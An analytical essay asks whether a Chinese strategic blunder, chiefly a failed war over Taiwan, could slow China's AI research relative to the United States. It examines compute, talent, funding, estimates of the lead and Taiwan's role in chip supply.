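# Could a strategic blunder by China's leadership slow its AI research, and should AI risk strategy plan for it?

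## What is the scenario, and why does it matter for AI risk?

Nearly all developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given date and the research that produces them, work in the United States or China. American companies lead, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Great powers sometimes do themselves serious harm, by starting a war and losing it or by mishandling a revolt at home, and the harm can spread to unrelated research. Such a blunder could change the rivalry between the two countries, which people who write about the risks of advanced AI, such as misuse or a loss of human control, tend to treat as fixed.

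The scenario is that something of this kind happens to China and slows its AI research. It can begin in two ways. A strategic blunder is a leadership decision whose costs to the state far exceed its gains, and which observers could have judged a mistake on what was knowable at the time. (Bad luck alone doesn't count.) The usual example is a failed attempt to seize Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. A secession crisis is a serious attempt by a region to leave the state, or unrest that the government treats as one. From either start, the argument runs through four claims:

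1. The leadership makes a costly mistake, or faces a secession crisis.
2. The crisis absorbs money, people and attention.
3. China's capacity for AI research falls.
4. It falls further than that of China's rivals.

Each claim can fail even if the ones before it hold. A government at war might spend heavily on AI instead of cutting its funding, and a crisis that hurts Chinese laboratories might hurt American ones as much. All four claims together are also less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 24%.

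### Why strategists would care

A common objection to slowing AI development to allow more time for safety work is that China would carry on and take the lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have used this argument. In 2024, for example, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

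People who want a slowdown accept a version of the same point. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, who holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed down more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. So the lead (how far one country's best systems are ahead of another's, usually in months) determines the slack, the time that a leading developer can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. On this reasoning, a blunder that set China back by a year would give the leading American laboratories up to a year more slack, though they might not spend it on safety.

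A longer lead may not translate so directly into slack. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer; the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". If nobody has a threshold in mind, a longer lead need not produce a decision to slow down. A war or a visible breakdown in China might change minds where benchmark scores have not, but this is a guess. Transformer also questions whether Beijing is racing in the way Washington imagines. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention artificial general intelligence, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led push for such a system would need. Washington may therefore be partly imagining the Chinese threat that a crisis would relieve.

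Writing about AI mostly mentions this scenario as a caveat. *Trajectories to 2036*, an online essay that seems to date from late 2022, sketches how the arrival of human-level AI by 2036 might play out between the United States and China, assuming the United States keeps a sustainable lead in semiconductors and AI research. It then lists events that could upset this picture long before 2036. These include a US-China war and a Chinese debt crisis, but also a European political or debt crisis, serious internal conflict in the United States and a nuclear event connected with Ukraine. Such events might leave one side clearly dominant or open the way to limited cooperation.

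One branch of the essay comes closer to the four claims. In it, war, economic conflict or some other disaster devastates one of the two countries so badly that it gives up the contest for human-level AI. In another branch, the loser stays strong enough to wait, and tries to steal, corrupt or destroy the winner's technology. The essay gives no probabilities, for lack of a rigorous way to estimate them. Beyond passages like these, there seems to be no developed literature on the exact scenario.

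### Slower, or slower than its rivals

Claims 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. In an absolute slowdown, China's AI research moves more slowly than it would have without the crisis. A relative slowdown occurs when the crisis slows China's research more than its rivals' research, and only a relative slowdown lengthens the rivals' lead.

Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Let *L* be the American lead in months when the crisis begins and *T* the length of the crisis in months. Let *u* and *c* be the speeds of American and Chinese research while it lasts, each as a share of its normal pace, and suppose that the two normal paces are equal. The lead at the end is then

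*L* + (*u* − *c*) × *T*.

If the United States leads China by seven months and a two-year crisis halves the speed of Chinese research, the lead grows to 19 months, provided American research continues at its usual speed. If the crisis halves American speed too, the lead stays at seven months, even though Chinese research has slowed severely. If American research drops to 40% of its usual speed, the lead shrinks to under five months. That last case is plausible in a war over Taiwan, because American developers also rely on chips made there.

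The formula wrongly treats the two speeds as independent. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so slower progress at the American frontier tends to slow China as well.

### What frontier research needs

Frontier research needs compute (the computing power to train and run AI systems, mostly specialised chips in data centres), researchers, money, electricity, access to foreign technology, and a government that at least tolerates the work. A crisis would affect some of these more than others, and China is shorter of some than of others.

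Compute is the scarcest input to Chinese AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* draws on work by IFP, an American think tank, which finds that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even after counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this cannot make up for missing chips and memory. A crisis that cut China's power supply somewhat would therefore slow its AI research less than one that cut its supply of chips.

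The evidence on researchers is mixed. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. But most of those who have already left do not return. Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Pay at Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer, had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. A small staff is easier to protect in an emergency, but losing a few dozen people does more damage.

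Funding looks more exposed. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea thinks the Chinese industry might stay unprofitable until 2030, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Unprofitable companies depend on investors' confidence. Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu AI, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put its market value at $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion at its Hong Kong stock market debut that January. A financial panic could cut off investor funding within weeks unless the state stepped in.

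Besides using foreign hardware, Chinese developers practise distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several leading laboratories dispute how much they owe to it. ChinaTalk prefers the cycling term "drafting" because followers also gain in other ways. They can adopt methods that American laboratories have already proven, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, and sometimes steal secrets. IFP estimates that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months.

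Drafting would help China catch up with fewer resources after a crisis if it kept its access to American models, but a war with the United States would probably end that access. Drafting also means that some of the slack a Chinese blunder could create may already exist. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held back their new models for six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the balance might hardly change.

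### China's position in late 2026

China's frontier models come from the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and from younger firms such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Most of these companies publish their best models as open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

Chinese AI labs work under export controls, which are government limits, imposed mainly by the United States and its allies, on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the controls developed. The US government began by restricting particular firms. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed broad controls on the computing hardware used for frontier AI, and further rounds followed in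 2023 and 2024. The American chip designer Nvidia responded by making chips for the Chinese market that complied with the rules. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for the V3 and R1 models that made it famous. The US government later required licences for another, the H20, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold stock.

Chinese developers have adapted to these limits. Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers "forked" software repositories related to language models, meaning they copied them to build on them. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per repository for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that use less compute after the 2022 controls. The study shows an association and can't prove that the controls caused the change, but it gives some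 reason to expect that a new shock would redirect some of the work as well as stop some of it.

By November 2026 the pressure had grown. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing capacity to Chinese customers. The industry had long known that such rentals were a way around the chip controls. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks advanced chips. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's domestic Ascend chips, which means rewriting software that it built for Nvidia's. American developers have also made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are harvesting 90 to 99% less data, but, as ChinaTalk notes, it expects attackers to find ways round its defences.

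### How far behind is China?

Analysts measure the gap in months by finding when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead.

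A lower figure comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI (2026) reported that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index. In April, for example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. This gap approximates the one between China and the United States only because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. The individual scores are also uncertain, with Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 running from 148.4 to 159.3.

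The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyberattack and defence skills. In July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed frontier models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In April, CAISI (2026) had put the same DeepSeek model about eight months behind on a wider set of tests.

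A single release can temporarily upset these estimates. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the race as reset. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the same month, found that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier systems on cyber tasks.

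The autumn estimates vary more widely. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3%, according to Mint, because DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the benchmark LiveBench and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. A percentage gap in scores can't be converted into months, and scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. In late November Tom's Hardware reported a much larger gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. The best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, after a change of method that had slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores. The outlet cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and thought that the curbs on distillation could widen the gap to nine.

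This evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories lag by about six to nine months in general capability, and by less on some tasks. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without any drafting. A crisis that cut Chinese laboratories off from American models and ideas might therefore come close to doubling the lead, even if it destroyed no data centres. Washington is already attempting part of that cut-off, so the lead could widen somewhat without any blunder in Beijing.

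## What would a failed war over Taiwan cost China?

*If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines what a failed war over Taiwan would do to China, while most research on such a war focuses on who would win. The report was published by the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank in Washington, and is based on two hypothetical conflicts set between 2026 and 2030.

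The smaller conflict lasts several weeks. After deadly clashes in the air and at sea, Chinese ships and aircraft surround Taiwan and try to impose a quarantine, in which China would control some of the shipping to the island and present this as law enforcement. American warships escort merchant vessels through without incident, and the two sides agree to de-escalate. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die.

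The larger conflict begins with an invasion. Chinese missiles hit Taiwan's armed forces and American forces in Japan and Guam. Chinese troops land, but Taiwanese and American strikes on ships and aircraft crossing the strait leave them short of supplies. After several months they withdraw, and China keeps only Kinmen and Matsu, small island groups close to its own coast. China loses about 100,000 people. The introduction gives this figure as personnel lost, but the military chapter gives it as deaths alone and adds several hundred thousand wounded, captured or missing. The combined total would be at least half of China's active-duty ground forces. The United States loses 6,000 people and Japan 1,500, civilians included.

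The contributors were given these outcomes as a starting point, not as forecasts, and nobody in the study estimates how likely an invasion is to fail. The authors also hope to strengthen deterrence by convincing Beijing that failure would do China serious harm. That is a reason to rely more on their explanations of how the harm would occur than on adjectives such as "catastrophic".

### The escalation dilemma

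China's growth used to come from an investment boom. Credit grew by about 18% a year from 2007 to 2016, but since 2017 it has averaged just over 9%, and the property market has collapsed. Households have not made up the difference, and the government has little room to do so because its revenue has been flat for six years and its combined deficit is close to 9% of GDP, or about $1.5 trillion. That leaves foreign demand as the remaining source of growth. Exports equal about 20% of China's GDP, compared with 10% in the United States, and support around 13% of Chinese jobs. RAND's *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* also describes the economy and employment as highly dependent on exports.

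Greitens and colleagues call the resulting problem an escalation dilemma. Beijing has to look willing to go further to frighten Taiwan, but it also has to promise a quick return to normal to keep its customers and investors. The longer Taiwan and its partners hold out against a quarantine, the more likely economic interests are to force China to back down. Beijing might escape the dilemma by acting fast, for instance by briefly turning ships away from Taiwan, extracting a concession and stopping before anyone could respond.

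The costs would rise sharply once a clash made war look possible and investors had to price it in. Until then, investors mostly ignore the chance of a full-scale war because they think it would be ruinous for China and therefore improbable. To illustrate with invented odds, if investors expect a war to cost China 11% of GDP and put its chance at 1%, the expected loss is 0.11% of GDP. If a clash raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss rises to 2.2% before any factory has closed. Investors then sell Chinese assets, the currency falls, and the central bank has to spend its reserves or tighten credit at home.

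The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, expects a similar sequence. According to its paper *Scared Strait*, the market reaction to an actual or imminent conflict would at first far exceed the effect of any financial sanctions. Damage to the rest of the economy would come later, and would probably reach the same scale only with a blockade, combat between American and Chinese forces, or something comparable.

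In the quarantine scenario, China stays mostly below this threshold. The mainland ports along the strait account for about 5% of the country's seaborne cargo capacity, and manufacturers hold enough chips for several weeks. Tens of billions of dollars might leave the country each week during intense fighting, but Greitens and colleagues think the central bank could keep the financial system stable. Markets might recover soon afterwards. Companies would regain confidence more slowly, and some would permanently move their suppliers and new factories elsewhere.

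Existing foreign factories would mostly stay where they are. The paper gives the stock of foreign direct investment in China as $3.6 trillion in one passage, citing the UN's trade and development body, and as $2.8 trillion in another, citing a Chinese statistical bulletin with 2023 data. It doesn't reconcile the two, so neither figure is a safe basis for calculating a loss.

A few weeks of this kind would probably have little effect on AI research. The invasion could slow it, and the escalation dilemma offers the least protection in that case, because Beijing would start a major war only if it had already decided to accept the economic consequences.

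### What the trillions measure

Greitens and colleagues claim that even a limited conflict would devastate China's economy, and they cite two outside estimates in support. Rhodium Group, an economic research firm, estimates losses of at least $2–3 trillion, and Bloomberg estimates about $10 trillion. Both figures cover the whole world's losses, not just China's.

Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022) estimates that a blockade cutting off all of Taiwan's trade with the rest of the world would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk each year. The largest part is up to $1.6 trillion in revenue for companies that depend on Taiwanese chips. Another $565 billion is other trade with Taiwan, and more than $270 billion is Chinese trade that banks might stop financing. Rhodium states that these are not GDP losses, and the estimate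 leaves out sanctions and military escalation. The $3 trillion figure appears in later work by Rhodium and the Atlantic Council (2023), a think tank, on the trade and financial flows that severe G7 sanctions could disrupt. Disrupted flows can resume or take another route, so they also differ from lost output.

Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (January 2024) estimates how much world GDP would be lost in a war because of missing chips, trade barriers and financial panic. Bloomberg Economics (2026) updated the estimate to $10.6 trillion in the first year and broke it down by country.

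| Scenario | China's GDP | US GDP | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | −11% | −6.6% | −9.6% |
| Year-long blockade | −8.9% | −3.2% | −5.3% |
| Heightened tensions, no major crisis | −0.6% | −0.2% | −0.2% |

The U.S. Institute of Peace's *Costly Conflict* quotes an earlier, higher Bloomberg estimate of China's loss, 16.7%. Bloomberg modelled trade differently in the two versions, so the drop alone does not show that China has become safer.

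Bloomberg also models a different war from the failed invasion in the German Marshall Fund study. It assumes no particular winner and no fighting on the Chinese or American mainland. It sets the war's length at a year to make the result comparable with its other work, though it considers a few months more plausible. The American loss could be larger than the table shows, because the model leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and may understate a crash in American stock markets, which depend heavily on optimism about AI.

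On these numbers, China would lose more than the United States in both a war and a blockade, but that alone would barely change the AI race. If research slowed exactly in line with GDP, American laboratories would work at 93.4% of their normal pace during a war and Chinese ones at 89%. The American lead would grow by about half a month over a year of war, and by about 0.7 months over a year of blockade. It would grow noticeably more only if the damage fell much more heavily on Chinese AI than on the Chinese economy as a whole.

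### An army to rebuild and fewer friends

The Chinese armed forces would lose almost nothing in the quarantine, and they would gain practice at stopping and boarding ships, which is hard to rehearse. The military chapter adds an intermediate case. China blockades Taiwan and fires missiles at it, but backs down after half a dozen ferries heading to Chinese invasion bases disappear, apparently sunk by American submarines. China could prepare a landing again within months.

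After a failed invasion, China would need two or three years before it could attempt another. Its most important shortage would be of the aircraft, naval vessels and civilian ferries that carry troops across the strait. It would also have used up much of its stock of precision missiles and lost pilots and special forces who take years to train. It could still bombard or blockade Taiwan, and it would probably keep up a blockade to save face.

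The political damage could be worse. A defeat on this scale would be impossible to hide, and purges of supposedly incompetent commanders might turn the army against the leadership. Greitens and colleagues end this scenario with officers backing a rival civilian leader, or even a coup. They also warn that a humiliated China would be strongly tempted to rearm and try again. If it did, years of military production would compete with civilian laboratories for engineers and money, but could also fund a good deal of military AI.

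The penalties other countries imposed would depend heavily on the scale of the violence. After a quarantine, the authors expect some countries, mostly rich democracies, to issue travel warnings, criticize China and expel some diplomats, with most of these measures lasting only a short time. After an invasion, many countries would act quickly, and some of the most advanced might break off diplomatic relations. But Russia, Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and Belarus would probably stand by China whatever happened, and more than 50 countries supported it in international votes over Hong Kong.

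### From national losses to AI laboratories

The German Marshall Fund study gives reasons to expect each of the national costs described here, but it does not cover AI research. How those costs would affect AI research is an inference.

Conscription is probably the weakest reason to expect a war to slow China's AI research. In the invasion scenario, China calls up about 500,000 reservists, extends the two-year terms of its conscripts and recalls soldiers who have recently left. Nothing in the scenario suggests that it would draft AI researchers, and a government that wanted advanced weapons would have good reason to exempt them. A careless draft could still hurt AI laboratories because they have so few staff, but officials could fix this by exempting a few thousand people. They might also move researchers from general AI models to military AI projects.

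Energy shortages would hurt the country as a whole more than its data centres. China imports large amounts of energy, mostly by sea. Greitens and colleagues expect a weaker currency to make these imports harder to afford, and in their intermediate scenario the American navy prepares to stop tankers bound for China. But ships, aircraft and lorries depend on oil more than computers do, and China has a large supply of electricity relative to its supply of chips. Rationing could still reach data centres if the government put arms factories and homes first. American strikes on the mainland power grid would put data centres at greater risk, but neither the German Marshall Fund scenarios nor Bloomberg's model includes them.

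Companies in China have plans to evacuate their non-Chinese employees in a crisis. Taiwanese staff are the most exposed. The 2020 census counted 157,886 permanent residents of Taiwan living on the mainland, many of them technical staff in manufacturing. If they left, it would hurt electronics factories first, and it would hurt AI developers only if it delayed the supply of servers or Chinese-made chips.

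The study covers emigration by Chinese researchers in less detail, and it is unclear whether a failed war would increase or reduce it. Some researchers would want to leave after a defeat, and those already abroad would have fewer reasons to return. But Beijing could stop people from leaving, and foreign governments might refuse them entry. Greitens and colleagues see a medium likelihood that, after a major war, some countries would ban travel by Chinese elites, among whom they count students. Such a ban would keep talent in China that might otherwise have gone to American laboratories.

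Public money would be scarcer after a failed war. China already has a documented deficit, and in this scenario it would also have to pay for new missiles, ships and aircraft. If 9% of GDP is about $1.5 trillion, Bloomberg's 11% loss is roughly $1.8 trillion, more than the entire current deficit, and tax revenue would fall along with output. It is less clear whether AI would lose funding. Bloomberg Economics expects Beijing to raise defence spending in a war, and officials could easily classify AI as defence. But local governments carry out much of China's public spending, and any support they give to AI companies would be easier to cut than wages or policing.

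Private investors could react much faster than the treasury. In mid-2022 foreigners held over $1 trillion in mainland Chinese bonds and shares, according to Rhodium Group, which expects them to sell in a conflict for fear of sanctions. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and American interest rates rose, a net foreign inflow of $51 billion a year into Chinese bonds and shares became an outflow of $289 billion. Greitens and colleagues expect a major war to cause a much larger outflow, and think Hong Kong would probably cease to be a global financial centre.

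That would hurt developers that raise money there, such as Z.ai, though this is an inference. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can fund their AI work from their other businesses, but a deep recession would shrink those too. American labs also depend on confident investors, so a panic that spread from Shanghai to New York would slow both sides. How much the American lead grew would depend on which government stepped in first and how much support it provided.

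Sanctions seem the most likely way for a failed war to hurt AI more than the rest of the economy. Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis* divides the options into sanctions on the financial system, on people and organisations tied to the party and army leadership, and on whole industries. An AI developer could fall under any of these. Greitens and colleagues rate the likelihood of bans on technology cooperation and sanctions on Chinese businesses as medium in a quarantine and high in a major war. Applied to AI, such measures could end Chinese companies' remaining access to rented chips abroad and to American models. That last point is not in the study, but it follows fairly directly from how Chinese developers work now.

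The effect of wartime sanctions on Chinese AI research would depend on what Washington had already cut off. If Chinese laboratories could no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia before the war, for example, a wartime ban on renting them would add nothing. Sanctions also need wide support, and Greitens and colleagues doubt that a coalition willing to bear the costs would form quickly in a small conflict. The Atlantic Council expects China's renminbi-based payment networks to grow and give Beijing more ways to soften the effect of Western sanctions. China would also retaliate, probably by limiting exports of critical materials to the United States. Several of the penalties might be temporary, since Greitens and colleagues expect limits on trade to ease once the fighting stopped. A laboratory that survived the war might therefore regain some of what it had lost a year or two later.

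A war would probably also stop Taiwan's chip factories, with large effects on both sides.

### Would winning be cheaper?

A successful invasion might spare China the humiliation and the threat to its leaders, and Greitens and colleagues accept that success could harm China less than the failure they describe. But China would have to govern about 23 million people who did not choose its rule. Blanchette and McGregor (2026) argue in *After the Invasion* that this would place a heavy and lasting burden on the Chinese state.

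In August 2024, scholars at a think tank in Xiamen, a mainland city facing Taiwan, published a paper urging Beijing to set up a shadow government for Taiwan at once. They admitted that opposition to unification had deepened on the island, that the model Beijing used in Hong Kong would not suit Taiwan, and that many Chinese officials lacked even a basic understanding of Taiwanese society. The paper soon disappeared from China's internet.

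Chinese rule over Taiwan could involve repression on a large scale. About a third of Taiwanese voters, some 6.5 million people, identify with the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as a source of hostility to China. Around 1.3 million adults want an immediate declaration of independence, and under Chinese rule they would risk prison for saying so. By comparison, Blanchette and McGregor estimate that China sent up to one million people to prisons and camps in Xinjiang from 2017. Taiwan is also richer than Xinjiang and better connected to the world, and its people are used to free elections and a free press.

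The occupation could therefore be a strategic blunder even if the invasion succeeded. It would drain China more slowly than a defeat, with less risk that the leadership would suddenly collapse. Blanchette and McGregor do not estimate its cost. The link to AI research is again inferred, and rather loose, because an occupation mainly needs soldiers, police and loyal administrators. It might even increase demand for AI, since Beijing would want to monitor a hostile population. Sanctions are the more plausible cause of a slowdown, because they would last longer after a conquest than after a retreat. China might also gain less than it hoped from taking the island, because Washington could extend its export controls there, as Bloomberg Economics points out.

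### Clashes with other neighbours

China could also blunder into a fight with India, Japan or the Philippines. There seems to be no comparable study of what such a fight would cost, so the comparison with Taiwan is based on how the cases differ.

A border clash with India would probably do China the least damage. The disputed frontier lies in the mountains, far from the main shipping lanes and chip factories, and Beijing has shown that it can keep such an incident small. After a deadly fight there in 2020, it waited eight months before acknowledging the deaths of a few soldiers, and many observers suspect far more died. Unless the fighting spread, the damage would probably be closer to Bloomberg's scenario of heightened tensions, in which China loses 0.6% of GDP, than to that of a war over Taiwan.

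Japan and the Philippines are both treaty allies of the United States, so a clash with either could turn into a war between China and the United States. Japan also supplies materials and machines that chipmakers need, and it belongs to the G7, whose governments Greitens and colleagues consider the most likely, after the US government, to punish China. A serious fight with Japan could therefore hurt Chinese AI developers more than one with the Philippines, even if American forces stayed out. In all three cases, Taiwan could keep exporting chips as long as the fighting stayed away from the island. The loss of chips accounts for most of the damage in Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, so a smaller war elsewhere would do less harm to both China and American developers.

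## Who would lose more computing power if Taiwan's chip factories stopped?

A war that stopped Taiwan's chip factories would cut the supply of new computing power to American and Chinese AI developers at the same time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI. It recommends that states make high-end AI chips at home. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay on how a war might upset AI forecasts, says however that China also gets much of its computing power from Taiwan. Its author thinks the United States might keep a good part of its advantage, but is unsure who would come out ahead.

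Both claims can be true, because the United States could lose a larger share of its supply than China and still own far more compute when the war ended.

### Where Taiwan enters the supply chain

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading AI chips. A fabrication plant, or fab, then prints each design onto silicon discs called wafers, in hundreds of steps. The hardest steps require lithography machines, which use light to draw the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines.

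Taiwan dominates this part of the industry. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, meaning a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Yadav and Reason write in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre that TSMC has half of all ASML machines. Foundries name their processes by size, such as "5 nanometres" or "3 nanometres". The names are now mostly marketing, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area. A 3-nanometre process fits about 315 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 185 million for a 5-nanometre process.

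The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory. In the last step, called advanced packaging, a factory joins the processor and memory into a single unit. TSMC also leads in packaging, with a method called CoWoS. Nvidia takes about 60% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity (Hart, 2026, *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*).

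A finished chip is of little use until someone builds it into a server, and Taiwanese companies do much of that work too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 partners on the island. AMD's competing system has a similar list of Taiwanese suppliers, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip.

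### 60% or 90%?

Estimates of Taiwan's share of world chipmaking run from about 60% to over 90%, mostly because they count different things. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, puts Taiwan's share at over 60% of foundry revenue and more than 90% of leading-edge production. Foundry revenue includes old and simple chips but excludes chips that companies make to their own designs. bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* uses nearly the same two numbers but applies the 60% to all the world's chipmaking capacity, which is a much broader category, so that figure is probably a mistake.

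A third version of the figure is that Taiwan has about 60% of capacity at 7 nanometres and below. This and the 90% figure can both be true, because 7 nanometres is no longer the leading edge and more companies can make chips with that process. In an invented example, the world has 100 units of capacity at 7 nanometres and below, 50 of them for the newest processes. If Taiwan has 46 of those 50 and 14 of the other 50, it has 92% of the leading edge and 60% of the total.

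The higher figure is the better guide for AI, because Taiwan makes virtually all of the advanced chips that the leading AI models need, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025). The figure seems fairly stable. Fortune (2023) put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at roughly 92%, and The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* still put Taiwan's share at over 90% in 2026, after TSMC had started production in Arizona.

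Each country's loss would depend on how much it buys from Taiwan and what it could get elsewhere, so Taiwan's 90% share doesn't mean that every country would lose 90% of its new chips.

### American production in late 2026

TSMC's first fab in Arizona has made chips in volume since late 2024, using a 4-nanometre-class process, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. By July 2026 it was producing processors for Nvidia's GB300, one of the chips American data centres buy in bulk.

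Those processors still fly to Taiwan for packaging, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) also lists packaging among the crucial steps that remain offshore. If a war closed Taiwan's airports tomorrow, Arizona could keep making wafers, but nobody in the United States would be ready to turn them into AI chips. Intel has its own advanced packaging lines in America and might take over some of the work, but its engineers would first have to adapt the products to a different packaging method and test them. American developers might therefore receive hardly any new AI chips of this kind in the first months of a war.

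The position should improve from 2027. TSMC plans to start mass production at its second Arizona fab in the third quarter of that year, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. Equipment for the third fab should arrive in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and workers are already preparing the site of the fourth. The full plan has ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. In December 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment, bringing the total to $365 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*.

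Announced investment is a poor measure of wartime chip supply. President Trump expects the United States to have half of all chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the Arizona plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition is decided. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in 2025 that the United States was unlikely to gain real independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. The opening of the packaging plants will probably matter more to wartime supply than the next few fabs.

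### Chinese production, and how developers adapted

Chinese developers get computing power by buying foreign chips (legally or through smugglers), renting foreign chips in data centres abroad, and using chips made in Chinese factories. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so a halt there would stop the supply of new foreign chips, whether bought or rented. Machines already running would keep working, although sanctions could end the rentals.

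Legal chip sales to China were uncertain even in peacetime. The Trump administration had relaxed some chip controls by August 2025, though it later tightened the rules on rentals. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that Washington would stop all sales in a war and crack down on smuggling, which seems a safe assumption. Nobody has good figures for smuggled chips, so it is hard to estimate how much computing power China would lose as a result.

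The third source would partly survive. American controls keep TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies, which have turned to the Chinese foundry SMIC. Hart puts SMIC's best stable process one to two generations behind TSMC's. Chinese AI chips are slower and less efficient than Nvidia's, and SMIC can't easily make more of them, because Dutch export rules keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. With older machines, SMIC has to expose each wafer more times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, the share of usable chips on each wafer, so outside estimates of Chinese output should have wide error bars.

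War would strain this production but might not stop it. The factories would still have their imported lithography machines, but these need spare parts and regular service, so losing foreign support would do damage over months or years. High-bandwidth memory could run short sooner. Chinese AI chips need it just as American ones do, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Stockpiles and Chinese-made memory could fill some of the gap. An American blockade would worsen all of these problems, but only bombing the factories could shut them down quickly.

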